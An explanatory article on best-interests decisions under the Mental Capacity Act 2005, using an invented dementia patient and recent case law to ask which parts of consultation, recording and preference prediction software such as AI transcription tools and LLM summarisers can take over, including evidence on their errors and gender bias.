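# Automating welfare and care decisions: what can be delegated to algorithms and what cannot

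## What does it mean to decide in someone's best interests?

A best-interests decision is one that a person makes for somebody else who lacks the capacity to make it. Dementia, a stroke, a severe learning disability or a week of delirium can leave an adult unable to choose where to live or whether to accept an operation. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs how others make these decisions for them. Public bodies, mainly local councils and the National Health Service (NHS), do much of this work, and such bodies already use software for related tasks, such as scoring people's needs or predicting who will come to harm. Whether software could also perform parts of the decision itself depends on what the decision consists of. Section 4 of the Act divides it into steps, which makes it a useful model outside England and Wales too.

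Mrs Hale, an invented example, is 84, has dementia and is leaving hospital. She once said she never wanted to live in a care home, but her daughter favours one. A neighbour says Mrs Hale is happiest at home. She has never appointed anyone to decide for her, and a social worker from the local council has to arrange where she will live next.

### When someone else decides, and who

Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision when it needs to be made. It is specific to each decision, so Mrs Hale may be well able to decide what to eat and whom to see but unable to decide where to live. The people around her must assume that she can decide until the evidence shows, on the balance of probabilities, that she cannot. Before concluding that she cannot, they must take all practicable steps to help her decide, and they may not infer incapacity merely because they think her choice is foolish.

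Under the legal test, a person lacks capacity to make a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to do at least one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use and weigh it, or communicate a decision. Someone who can retain the information only briefly may still have capacity. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of each choice and of not choosing, so the social worker would have to explain to Mrs Hale, in words that suit her, what a night alone at home might involve and what living in a care home would be like. If Mrs Hale cannot weigh this up, however patiently the social worker explains it, someone else has to decide.

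Who makes the decision depends on what the person arranged earlier and on what is about to be done. If the person signed and registered a lasting power of attorney for welfare while they had capacity, their attorney decides. The attorney must be an individual aged 18 or over, and can refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document expressly gives that power. The Court of Protection, a specialist court for people who lack capacity, can also make the decision or appoint a deputy to make it. Otherwise, the decision-maker is in practice whoever is about to act, such as a care worker helping a man to wash or a surgeon operating on him. Section 5 of the Act protects them from liability for acting without consent if they took reasonable steps to establish whether he lacked capacity, and reasonably believe that he does and that the act is in his best interests.

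In Mrs Hale's case, the social worker is accountable for the decision about her placement. *39 Essex Chambers best interests guide updated*, a post on the specialist law blog Mental Capacity Law and Policy, reports that the chambers' widely read practice guide now stresses that being accountable for a decision is different from having a right to make it. So the social worker is not entitled to choose the placement by her own preference, and Mrs Hale's daughter does not gain the authority to choose it by being next of kin.

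### The steps in section 4

Parliament left "best interests" undefined because, according to the government's explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the Act covers too wide a range of decisions and circumstances for one definition. Section 4 instead sets out a procedure. It first prohibits the decision-maker from reaching a conclusion merely from the person's age or appearance, or from a condition or behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. The notes give the example of someone who assumes that a physically disabled patient must have a poor quality of life and so should not be treated. The social worker may consider Mrs Hale's age and diagnosis along with everything else, but she may not decide on a care home merely because Mrs Hale is 84 and has dementia. A statistical model given only those facts would have no other basis for its conclusion.

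Next, the decision-maker must consider all the relevant circumstances. Section 4(11) limits these to circumstances she is aware of and that it would be reasonable to regard as relevant. There is no fixed list, so a fact that no form has a box for, such as a cat or a feud with a former neighbour who now lives in the proposed home, can be relevant in one case and no other.

The decision-maker must then ask whether the person is likely to regain capacity, and when. If the decision can wait, the person may be able to make it herself. Hospital patients with dementia are often more confused than usual because of an infection or an unfamiliar ward, and Mrs Hale might be able to decide for herself in six weeks. That possibility is a reason to make a temporary arrangement rather than sell her house.

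Under section 4(4), the decision-maker must, so far as reasonably practicable, permit and encourage the person to take part in the decision and to improve her ability to do so. This duty is separate from finding out what she wants. A social worker with a complete and accurate record of Mrs Hale's preferences could still breach it by never discussing the decision with her.

Under a narrower rule, nobody deciding whether life-sustaining treatment is in a person's best interests may act out of a wish for that person to die. According to the explanatory notes, this does not oblige doctors to continue a treatment that is not in the patient's best interests. The rule concerns the decision-maker's motive, so it would be odd to apply it to anything other than a human being.

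For most purposes, subsection (6) is the core of the section. The decision-maker must consider, so far as she can reasonably ascertain them, the person's past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence the person's decision, and any other factors the person would be likely to consider if able to. The subsection specifically mentions written statements made when the person had capacity, and according to the notes, well-considered ones are likely to carry particular weight. Mrs Hale left only a spoken remark. It counts, but the social worker would want to know when she made it, to whom, and what sort of place she had in mind. Mrs Hale's present feelings also count, even if she can't put them into a sentence.

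The decision-maker can learn much of this only from other people, so subsection (7) requires consultation with anyone the person has named, anyone who cares for her or has an interest in her welfare, and any attorney or deputy. They give their views on what would be best for her and, in particular, on her wishes and values. The decision-maker treats these views as evidence rather than counting them as votes. The daughter's preference for a care home is evidence about Mrs Hale's welfare, and so is the neighbour's report that she is happiest at home, which the social worker could easily miss because hospital forms rarely list neighbours. The duty applies where consultation is "practicable and appropriate". An emergency may rule it out, and the notes exempt choices such as whether to watch television, though a run of small decisions can add up to one that needs consultation. Professionals sometimes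 skip consultation altogether.

Someone who has done all this complies with section 4 if she reasonably believes that her decision is in the person's best interests. The test is objective, so a sincere belief is not enough, but the belief need not be correct. Two careful social workers could send Mrs Hale to different places and both act lawfully. A court must meet a stricter standard, because it has to be satisfied that the decision really is in Mrs Hale's best interests. In either case someone must hold a belief and be able to give grounds for it, which is one reason the legal limits on delegating such decisions to software are unsettled.

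The Act's opening principles add another duty. Before acting, the decision-maker must consider whether she could achieve the purpose as effectively in a way that is less restrictive of the person's rights and freedom. To do this, she first has to state the purpose. If the aim is for Mrs Hale to eat, take her tablets and not lie on the floor all night after a fall, the social worker needs a reason for passing over daily visits, an alarm and a trial fortnight at home. But the duty is only to consider such options, so she does not automatically have to choose a less restrictive plan that would work less well.

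The duty to look for a less restrictive option has arguably become more important in 2026. A placement that deprives someone of liberty needs separate legal authority, with its own safeguards, but the Supreme Court narrowed that category of placements this year in a case from Northern Ireland. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026) describes an early application of the ruling. Judge Burrows concluded that a 25-year-old man with a learning disability and autism was not confined in the relevant legal sense, although he will never be free to leave any place where he can live safely. If more residents now fall outside those safeguards, they depend more on the duty to look for a less restrictive option.

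### Whose point of view counts

Professionals must also have regard to a statutory Code of Practice, but the main Code dates from 2007 and the government has never updated it. A 2022 draft went no further than consultation, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*. Meanwhile, judges have changed how people interpret the Act, especially how much the person's own outlook should count.

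There are at least three standards for deciding on someone else's behalf. One is substituted judgement, which means choosing what the person would have chosen, wise or not. American law on medical treatment uses it widely. Another is best interests, which means choosing what is best for the person, all things considered. The explanatory notes to the 2005 Act distinguish sharply between the two. Under the notes, best interests is an objective test in which what the person would have wanted is one factor, and no factor has priority over another.

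On that reading, a decision-maker could note Mrs Hale's wishes and then do what a sensible person would want. The UK Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013). Mr James went into hospital in May 2012 and spent months on a ventilator, with a stroke and repeated infections. He lacked capacity to decide about his treatment but seemed to recognise his family and enjoy their visits. The hospital asked for a declaration that it could lawfully withhold cardiopulmonary resuscitation and other painful or invasive treatments if he got worse. His family objected. The trial judge refused the declaration, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision, partly because it held that the test of a patient's wishes was what a reasonable patient would think.

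Lady Hale, with whom the other justices agreed, held that this was wrong. (The invented patient shares her name by coincidence.) Decision-makers must consider the patient's welfare in the widest sense, social and psychological as well as medical, and must try to see the treatment as he does, or probably would if he were able to consider it. A treatment is not futile if it lets him resume a life that he would regard as worthwhile, even if it does nothing for the underlying disease. His wishes and values matter because they are part of what makes a choice right for him. The family still lost the appeal because, by the time the Court of Appeal heard the case, Mr James had deteriorated so far that the treatments were no longer in his interests. He died on 31 December 2012. So *Aintree* kept the best-interests test rather than replacing it with substituted judgement. There is a strong presumption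 in favour of staying alive, and the decision-maker still weighs benefits against burdens, but she has to assess them largely as they would look to the patient.

The third standard, the "best interpretation of will and preferences", goes further. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the disability convention, argued in its General Comment No. 1 of 2014 that this standard must replace best interests for adults. It applies when, after significant efforts, nobody can determine what the person wants. Others then act on the most faithful reading they can make of everything she has expressed, by whatever means. The UK has ratified the convention, but Parliament has not made it part of domestic law.

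The main question in Mrs Hale's case is whether anything may outweigh her will once others have established it. Under substituted judgement, she goes home if she would have chosen to go home and risk a fall. The committee's standard probably leads to the same result, though it gives more weight to what she expresses now. Under best interests, her wish counts heavily, but the danger could still outweigh it. Supporters of the committee's view argue that "best interests" lets professionals covertly apply their own preference for safety. That is a fair criticism of much practice, but the same preference can affect decisions under the committee's standard, because somebody has to choose between interpretations when the evidence is thin or conflicting.

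Evidence of a person's past views can also conflict with evidence of how they are now. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *The Court of Protection, medical treatment, and challenges to received wisdom* (2026) reports Mr Justice McKendrick's decision on whether to continue tube-feeding "RFA", a woman of 60 who had suffered a severe brain injury five years earlier. Her family remembered her as a fighter. The judge thought it hard to establish from such memories what she would have wanted in a condition she could not reasonably have contemplated, and he added that even a well-proved view might deserve limited weight. He relied more on her present state. She was calm and free of pain, she followed her husband and daughter with her eyes, and she responded to music, all of which fitted her lifelong devotion to her family and to art. He decided, by a fine margin, that the feeding should continue.

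Mrs Hale's remark has a better basis than that, because most people can imagine a care home reasonably well, and many have visited one. But she may have been picturing the homes of thirty years ago, or herself without dementia, so the social worker has to ask what she had in mind.

### Clinical decisions are not exempt

*Aintree* left a gap, because neither a patient nor a court acting on the patient's behalf can order a doctor to give a treatment. Many doctors concluded that there were two stages, in which clinicians first decide which treatments to offer and someone then makes a best-interests decision among them. *Decision making about life sustaining treatment for patients with severe brain injury* (2026) records that an Oxford workshop used this division as its framework. Days or weeks before the workshop met, the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Lesley Barnor Townsend v Epsom and St Helier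 University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2026) had cast doubt on the first stage.

Mr Barnor had a series of strokes starting in April 2025, never regained consciousness and depended on dialysis. On 30 January 2026 his dialysis line failed, and his doctors, who all thought he had no prospect of meaningful neurological recovery, decided not to insert a new long-term one. His family believed they had seen signs of improvement. One of his daughters asked the Court of Protection for permission to bring the dispute before it. The judge refused, reasoning that the court had no option to consider because the doctors were no longer offering dialysis. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 23 February and ordered a best-interests hearing for the 27th, but Mr Barnor died on the morning of the hearing.

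In the judgment of 3 March, Lord Justice Baker held that every decision about the care and treatment of an incapacitated adult must be a best-interests decision under section 4, with "no carve out for 'clinical decisions'". If the family and the doctors still disagree about life-sustaining treatment after discussion or mediation, the responsible NHS commissioning body must take the case to court. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Is there space for clinical decision-making in relation to incapacitated adults?* (2026) sets out the key passages, including the limit that the court still cannot compel doctors to give a treatment they consider clinically inappropriate. Baker expected judges in many such cases to agree with the doctors, sometimes quickly. Even so, going to court means that someone outside the hospital scrutinises the reasons.

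The law firm Capsticks argued in *Clinical decisions versus best interests* (2026) that the ruling appears to conflate clinical discretion with best interests and will send more disputes to court. The Supreme Court gave the hospital trust permission to appeal on 29 June 2026 and listed the hearing for 12 and 13 January 2027, according to its case page for *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2026). The Court of Appeal's rule stands for now. If the Supreme Court upholds it, a hospital that stopped treating an incapacitated patient on the basis of a computed prognosis could not call that a purely clinical matter outside section 4.

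### Best interests, funding and risk

Another difficulty is how *Townsend* fits with *N v ACCG* (2017), an earlier Supreme Court case about funding. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, the parents of a disabled man wanted him to visit the family home, but the responsible NHS body was not prepared to fund the extra trained carers he would have needed. The justices held that the Court of Protection can choose only between options that the person would have had if he had capacity. It cannot order a public body to pay for a better option, and it may refuse to hold a hearing that would serve no useful purpose. 39 Essex Chambers' *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2026) leaves the relationship between the two rulings to future cases.

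Whatever the Supreme Court does, *N* shows why it is worth separating a best-interests decision from an allocation of funded care. An allocation settles how much support a public body will pay for. The council assesses what Mrs Hale needs help with, applies its eligibility rules and sets a budget or a number of hours. It does this for people with full capacity too, and it may aim for consistency between claimants in a way that a best-interests decision cannot. Even when the allocation isn't made first, it determines which options are available. If the council will pay for three short visits a day and Mrs Hale needs someone there at night, and neither she nor her family can pay, she may not have the option of living safely at home. A social worker who then writes that a care home is "in her best interests" has presented a funding decision as a best-interests decision, and the family may challenge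 the wrong decision.

Risk screening sorts people by how likely some event is, such as a fall or a return to hospital within a month, usually so that staff can decide whom to look at first. A screening tool might put Mrs Hale's chance of a serious fall at home this year at 30 per cent (both she and the figure are invented). That would be useful to know, but it would not show that she should avoid the risk, which depends on what she would be giving up and how much she minds. A high score may justify assessing her sooner or funding an alarm without justifying moving her out of her home.

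### Kinds of software

In this field, "algorithm" can mean several different things. A rule-based algorithm uses fixed rules written by people to turn recorded answers into a result. For example, a council might give points for needing help with washing, dressing and meals, and convert Mrs Hale's total into weekly hours of care. Anyone with the rules and her answers could work out her hours by hand. A predictive model uses statistics to estimate an unknown fact or a future outcome from past cases, as the imaginary fall score does. Its developers choose the data and the outcome, but the relationship between them comes from the past cases, and nobody has to write it down as a rule.

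A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and can summarise, answer questions and draft documents. It could condense Mrs Hale's hospital notes into a page or draft the record of the social worker's decision. It could also write a fluent recommendation about where she should live.

These labels describe how the software works, not what part it plays in the decision. Decision support informs a decision that a human remains free to make differently. An automated decision system is software whose output settles or strongly shapes a decision, whether it follows written rules or a learned model. The same fall score could serve as either. If the social worker reads it, talks to Mrs Hale and the neighbour, and makes up her own mind, it is decision support. If a high score sends the case to a panel that approves only care-home places, or if she needs a manager's signature to depart from it and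 rarely has time to ask, the score strongly shapes the decision, even though her name is on the form.

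## Can software gather the facts and consult the people who know the person?

Before deciding where Mrs Hale will live, the social worker has to consult the people who know her and help her take part in the decision. This involves working out whom to ask, contacting them, asking questions, following up, noticing who stands to gain, recording the answers, summarising them for the file and taking them into account. Software already does some of these jobs well.

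### Finding the right people

The names are often in the records already, but a care record can contain decades of notes. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, points out that no practitioner has time to read all of it, and that people have come to avoidable harm because workers missed important details. An LLM can search years of notes for anyone described as a friend, neighbour or carer. It would probably find Mrs Hale's neighbour if a nurse had once written that the neighbour rang the ward. Checking for an attorney is easier still, because a lasting power of attorney has no effect until the Office of the Public Guardian registers it. Software cannot find someone whom nobody has recorded, but a social worker might, by asking Mrs Hale who brings her shopping or by noticing whose number is on the fridge.

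Knowing whom to consult is of little use unless somebody contacts them. Mrs Justice Theis's judgment in *Cwm Taf Morgannwg University Health Board v RW & Anor* (2026) concerns a hospital that had the name of the right person and did not call her. RW was 72, with advanced dementia and a brain injury, and had no family. In 2020 he had appointed a solicitor, Meinir Evans, as his attorney for health and welfare. She says she sent the health board the document on 8 December 2025, during an earlier hospital stay. He went back into hospital on 24 December, and five days later his care home told hospital staff that she was the person to contact.

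On 6 January doctors tried to feed him through a tube in his nose. He pulled it out, and on 8 January they decided against replacing it and turned to comfort care, with end-of-life drugs ready in case he needed them. Nobody consulted Ms Evans. She found out through the care home on 12 January and spent much of the next day at the hospital trying to get staff to accept that she was his attorney. She applied to the Court of Protection on 14 January. According to the judgment, the hospital first contacted her about his treatment plan on 15 January.

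Once the attorney and the doctors met on 19 January, they agreed a plan. RW returned to his care home on the 23rd and died there four days later, in his own room, with staff who knew him well. The health board apologised and admitted that it had acted unlawfully by failing to consult her. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) adds that the judge also penalised the board in costs, because RW's care changed only after the attorney went to court. Such failures are not uncommon, according to the chambers, but it was unusual for the attorney to be an experienced solicitor.

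It is unclear whether earlier consultation would have prolonged his life. Ms Evans believed that the care home could have got him to eat. The health board denied ever withdrawing treatment for a reversible condition. It cited national guidance that there is no good evidence that tube-feeding helps people with dementia live longer. An inquest is likely to examine the question.

Software could have matched the attorney's document to the patient, put an alert on his chart and sent Ms Evans a message on Christmas Eve. She did get some information, because she asked the ward for news on 2 January and staff told her that he was doing better. *Consultation with Health and Welfare Attorneys/Deputies* (Kitzinger, 2026) reports that the health board's barrister emphasised this contact at the hearing. The judge replied that it was not enough, because clinicians have to seek out attorneys and consult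 them. An automatic update service would have kept Ms Evans better informed, but the hospital would still have been in breach of the Act.

### Making contact and asking

Software can do most of the work of arranging contact, such as finding a time that suits the daughter, sending her a video link and reminding her the day before. Little is lost by leaving this to software, except when people don't respond. If Mrs Hale's neighbour never answers calls from unknown numbers, a system that closes the task after three attempts would leave the neighbour out of the consultation. A human has to notice that the neighbour hasn't replied and knock on her door.

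Software can also do some of the asking. An online form can put the same questions to everyone, and an LLM with a synthetic voice can phone a relative and ask follow-up questions. Some people may find it easier to admit to a machine that they can't cope, but others will give it short answers or hang up. Knowing which answers to pursue is harder. If the neighbour says that Mrs Hale is "happiest at home", a good interviewer asks when the neighbour last saw her there, at what time of day, and what Mrs Hale was doing. A well-designed voice system could ask all that too, but it is less likely to detect that the neighbour started to say something about the daughter and decided not to.

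Software can sometimes find signs of a conflict of interest, such as a joint bank account, but working out which outcome an interest favours takes more knowledge of the situation. Suppose the daughter will inherit Mrs Hale's house. Councils in England generally count the value of an empty house when they work out what a care-home resident must pay, and ignore it while the owner still lives there. By arguing for the move, the daughter may therefore be reducing her own inheritance, which makes her concern for her mother's safety more believable. A simple rule would instead flag her as having something to gain. She may also be worn out after two years of driving over every evening. That would give her another reason to want the move, and she is more likely to mention it to someone who asks how she is managing.

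### The person's own part

Technology can do a lot to help people take part in decisions about themselves. Someone who cannot speak may be able to point to symbols on a tablet that reads them aloud, or choose words with an eye-tracking device. An LLM can rewrite a care home's brochure in short sentences, and photographs of the bedroom and garden can go beside them.

Translation software can be useful for people who are losing a second language, as sometimes happens in dementia. Relatives often interpret for them, and if Mrs Hale needed an interpreter, her daughter might end up translating her mother's answer about the care home the daughter favours. Software would avoid this conflict of interest, but it may turn a broken or half-finished sentence into a fluent one, whereas a professional interpreter can tell the social worker that the sentence made no sense.

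None of these aids can establish what a person means. RW could not speak, and on 10 January nurses recorded that he clamped his mouth shut when they tried to feed him. He might have been refusing food, in discomfort or reacting to strangers on a busy ward. His attorney's barrister argued that hospital staff were unlikely to have the time to coax him or to know him as well as the care home did. He did eat on 20 and 21 January. A camera could have recorded each time he closed his mouth, but the carers who had fed him before were best placed to interpret why, and the hospital had not asked them.

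Speech can be just as ambiguous. People with dementia often ask to go home when they are at home, and may mean a childhood house or somewhere that feels safe. If Mrs Hale says on the ward that she wants to go home, even a perfect transcript won't show what she is asking for. The social worker can come back in the morning, when Mrs Hale is less tired, and look at photographs of both places with her, and could also take her to see the care home. Visits like these help Mrs Hale form a view as well as express one, which is part of what the Act requires.

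### From a visit to a case note

Councils have been quickest to hand recording and summarising to software. An AI transcription tool starts with a recording of the visit, usually made on a phone or laptop. A speech-recognition model turns the sound into text and labels the speakers. An LLM then reorganises the text into the document the social worker has chosen, such as a short case note, a letter or a long assessment with the council's own headings. She corrects the draft and copies it into the case-management system, where the next professional will read it as part of Mrs Hale's record.

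Errors can enter at each stage. An NYU guide for researchers warns that transcription tools sometimes add words that are not in the recording, get whole sentences wrong or attribute speech to the wrong person. A tool that mixed up the speakers at Mrs Hale's kitchen table could record her daughter's preference for a care home as Mrs Hale's own. Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies AI's effects on society, warned at a February 2026 webinar that these tools can perform worse for people with speech impediments, strong accents or English as a second language (CELCIS, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*). Many people who need adult social care have had strokes or other conditions that affect speech, so the tools may be least accurate for some of the people who are already hardest to understand.

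The LLM also has to leave things out. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* describes an argument that such a tool is more like another clinician in the room than a stenographer, because it selects and rewords what people said. Social workers told Bruff's team about drafts that dwelt on the weather or somebody's pets when the important matter was that parents' intense arguments at home were distressing their child. But a tool adjusted to leave out pets would also leave out Mrs Hale's cat, which may be her main reason for wanting to stay at home.

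The microphone also doesn't pick up anything silent, such as Mrs Hale glancing at her daughter before each answer. A social worker who no longer has to take notes may be more likely to notice that glance, but she has to add it to the draft herself.

### Who checks the draft?

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Scribe and prejudice?* (12 February 2026) examines how social workers handle these drafts. The researchers held 39 interviews, covering 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, mostly with social workers who had used the tools. They also interviewed managers who buy and evaluate the tools, and specialists from industry and universities. The fieldwork ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to the advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026).

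Social workers were responsible for checking and correcting the tool's output. Developers and councils relied on this, and the social workers accepted it as part of their professional duty, but nobody had settled what an adequate check involves. Some went through each draft line by line and saved no time. Others spent about two minutes looking for glaring mistakes before pasting the text into the council's system. Interviewees were confident that they caught the errors in their own records, yet some said they had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records. Either some people overestimate how well they check, or the confident ones happened to be the careful ones.

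In the most serious example, a social worker used a tool to summarise a conversation. The draft indicated that the client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had said nothing of the kind. The social worker noticed the error and deleted it before it reached the council's system. Otherwise, later readers would have had little reason to doubt it. An invented remark like that in Mrs Hale's file could easily persuade a cautious panel to favour a care home, and Mrs Hale might never learn why.

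The study cannot show how common such errors are, because it interviewed few people and its examples are ones that people noticed and remembered. It also has no comparison with ordinary notes, which a tired social worker may write from memory two days after the visit. Parker (2026), in an article for the institute also called *Scribe and prejudice?*, writes that a tool used responsibly might do as well as an overstretched social worker, or better. Councils seldom collect the evidence that would settle this, because many buy the tools to save money and so evaluate them mainly by the time they save.

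Some authorities in the study had banned the tools from statutory work, and some police forces had banned them from joint meetings with social workers. The lawyers at 39 Essex Chambers, who found the study disturbing, object mainly to tools that complete assessments of capacity or best interests as well as transcribing interviews.

### What a faithful summary can leave out

A careful reader who was in the room can catch an invented remark about suicide, because she knows nobody made it. Omissions and changes of emphasis are harder to spot. Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, designed an experiment to detect them. He took descriptions of 617 older people's needs, written by social workers in one London authority between 2010 and 2020, and used an LLM to make a copy of each with only the person's gender changed, so that Mrs Smith became Mr Smith. Four models then summarised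 both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

Two of the models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, were from 2024. The other two, BART and T5, were from 2019 and served as benchmarks. Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences in the themes or words it used, while Gemma showed the most. Gemma's summaries of men contained about 5 per cent more words about physical health than its summaries of otherwise identical women (15,065 against 14,391), and about 8 per cent more words about mental health. The gap was wider for some words. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women.

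The differences were modest on average but large in some cases. Given matching notes about a man and a woman, Gemma described the man as 84, living alone, with a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package. It described the woman as "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations. Mrs Hale is 84 and lives alone, and a manager who read only a summary like the woman's might well put her lower on the list. BART, the older Meta model, said in one woman's summary that she kept making unwise decisions about her care, but left this out of the matching man's. That could matter a good deal to someone about to assess her capacity.

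The models rarely made things up. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a diagnosis that was not in the original. Most of the differences between Gemma's summaries for men and women arose because it left details out of the women's or described them vaguely. For example, delirium, a chest infection and Covid in a man's summary became "health complications" in a woman's. Because that phrase is true, a social worker checking it against her memory of the visit would find nothing to correct. She could detect the bias only by comparing it with the summary of an otherwise identical man, which she would not have in practice.

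Rickman did not test whether such summaries change how much care people receive. All the texts were short, and the 2024 models were small and have since been overtaken by newer ones, so his figures are weak evidence of how biased any council's current tool is. The difference between Llama 3 and Gemma will probably stay relevant for longer, since it means a council can't assume that one model is fair because a similar one was. A council could run the same test on its own records before buying a tool, using the code Rickman published.

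People also leave out details. One of RW's doctors quoted a care-home planning note from June 2025, in which staff had written that RW, when he could still communicate, had said he did not want resuscitation and wished to remain in the care home. The doctor's statement omitted the note's last sentence, in which staff undertook to contact RW's solicitor about any advance decisions. Ms Evans had never seen the note, and said that by June 2025 RW could not have expressed such complex thoughts. Before relying on the note, someone needed to ask who had heard RW say these things, and when. Anyone who read only a summary saying "does not want resuscitation" would have been less likely to ask.

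### The time saved

Social workers have good reasons to want these tools. According to Parker, they spend only about a fifth of their week face to face with the people they support, and 85 local authorities were using one such tool in 2025. This uptake came despite the profession's earlier wariness of AI. In interviews by Wassall and Zilka (2024), social workers unanimously disliked the idea of automated decision systems but were interested in other uses.

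The reported savings vary widely. Some of the social workers in the Ada Lovelace study halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the CELCIS webinar that staff in a pilot with the council's adult protection team had saved up to nine hours a week. The Ministry of Justice reports a 75 per cent cut in note-taking time from a pilot with probation officers. In Dumfries and Galloway, 1,100 staff had taken the training but only about 300 used the tool regularly, and they are presumably the ones it suits best. A high figure can also be partly a sign of weak checking, because a social worker who skims each draft will report a larger saving than one who reads it properly.

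Even with those reservations, the benefit looks real and goes beyond paperwork. Some social workers worked normal hours for the first time in years. Many said they listened better without a laptop between them and the family. One used the time she saved to message the children in her care about their day at school, which no statutory form required. A social worker who saves even three hours a week could visit Mrs Hale twice and also see the neighbour, but whether she gets to do that depends on her managers. Morgan said he had ruled out using the tool to cut costs, but he knew of other areas that had used the time saved to give social workers more cases.

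### Being heard by someone who can change her mind

Even a tool that finds everyone to consult, asks good questions and produces an accurate, unbiased summary may fall short, because consultation is arguably more than data collection. On this view, the decision-maker owes the people she consults a hearing, and only someone who can change her own mind can give them one.

The Act supports this less than one might expect. The duty to consult exists for Mrs Hale's benefit, and her daughter is not entitled to be heard just because she wants to be. If families gave franker and fuller accounts to a tool than to a hurried social worker, Mrs Hale might be better off with the tool. Talking to a social worker is also worth little if the social worker has already decided to move her into a care home.

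But RW's case suggests that a hearing can bring two sides to agree, which collecting their opinions cannot. Ms Evans had gone to court asking for hospital treatment of any reversible condition, and a survey a week before the meeting on 19 January would have recorded a disagreement. After the meeting, she agreed that he should not go back to hospital even for a chest infection, and the hospital agreed to return him to carers who were used to feeding him.

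The hospital's duty to consult Ms Evans also did not depend on how much she could tell it. Kitzinger thought that she seemed to know little about RW's values, so she may have been a poor source of information about what he would have wanted. But RW had chosen her to make decisions for him, and she could decide about any treatment on offer that fell within her authority. Mrs Hale's daughter and neighbour have no such authority, and the reason to consult them is that doing so may benefit Mrs Hale.

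Carers seem to judge how well a service gathers information separately from how it treats people. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which carers in England read one of three versions of a care-needs assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, an AI tool wrote a summary that the social worker checked. The third also used the AI tool but didn't mention a check. Jed Meers told the CELCIS webinar that ratings fell sharply on almost every measure when no check was mentioned. The checked tool scored higher than handwritten notes on whether the process would provide enough information for a fair decision, but lower on whether it treated the person as a person and not just a case. The carers were reacting to short written scenarios, so the results are only weak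 evidence of how a real visit would feel.

A machine could in principle also respond to objections. An LLM will revise a draft recommendation when the daughter disagrees with it, though it may do so only because she disagreed. As long as the social worker makes the decision, her own view has to be open to change. She doesn't need to make every phone call herself, and she can read a transcript of someone else's first conversation with the neighbour. But she has to go back to the daughter and the neighbour with the plan she is leaning towards while she can still drop it.

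On a form, the daughter might write "care home, for safety". When the social worker asks what she is afraid of, she describes finding her mother on the kitchen floor one morning, after a whole night there. The social worker tells the neighbour that she is worried about the mother being alone at night. The neighbour has a key and rarely goes to bed before one, but had never offered to look in because nobody had told her there was a problem. The daughter may accept a trial fortnight with her mother at home and an alarm that rings next door. Or she may point out that the neighbour is 81 and waiting for a hip operation, in which case the social worker has to reconsider the plan.

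## Can an algorithm tell what the person would have wanted?

Even after good conversations with the daughter and the neighbour, the social worker may not know what Mrs Hale would have chosen. Mrs Hale once said that she never wanted to live in a care home, but nobody knows whether she would have preferred the risk of another night on the kitchen floor to moving into one. Ethicists, doctors and computer scientists have proposed software, called a preference predictor, to estimate what a person in this position would have wanted. It would supply evidence about the person's past wishes and values. Most of that evidence now comes from relatives, so the predictor's usefulness depends partly on how good relatives are at providing it.

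### How often relatives get it right

Surrogates correctly predict patients' treatment choices about 68 per cent of the time, according to the usual estimate, which comes from a 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler. Their 2007 paper, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, explains that the review covered 16 studies with the same basic design. Researchers asked patients which treatments they would want in imagined situations where they could no longer decide, and separately asked each patient's surrogate to predict the patient's answers. In one situation, the patient has been in a coma on a breathing machine for months after a stroke, recovery is unlikely, and the heart stops. Altogether, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates gave 19,526 pairs of answers to 151 scenarios.

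"Right" here means matching what someone told a researcher about a situation they were not in. A better test is hard to devise, because nobody can ask an unconscious patient. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse at the bedside, where they are frightened and grieving. More than 90 per cent of the scenarios concerned treatment needed to save or prolong life, so the figure is a poor guide to how well Mrs Hale's daughter would predict her mother's views on care homes.

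Surrogates can also agree with patients often while having little insight into what each patient wants. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of 200 patient-surrogate pairs and four stroke scenarios, reports 76.5 per cent agreement overall. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates matched the patients 96 per cent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, and surrogates identified only one of the five who did not. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. Surrogates can score well by predicting what nearly everybody wants, but patients with unusual wishes are the ones who need them most.

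The 2006 review found that surrogates were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had talked to them about treatment. In *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, earlier conversations seemed only to make surrogates less likely to answer that they didn't know. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* tabulates studies with scenarios about brain disease or confusion, in which median agreement was 71 per cent. Two of these, small studies of 50 and 60 pairs, did find a benefit from conversation. In the first, from 1994, surrogates were noticeably more accurate if they had discussed the patient's preferences beforehand, and in the second, from 1997, they did better after listening to the patient talk about values.

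### Predicting from people like her

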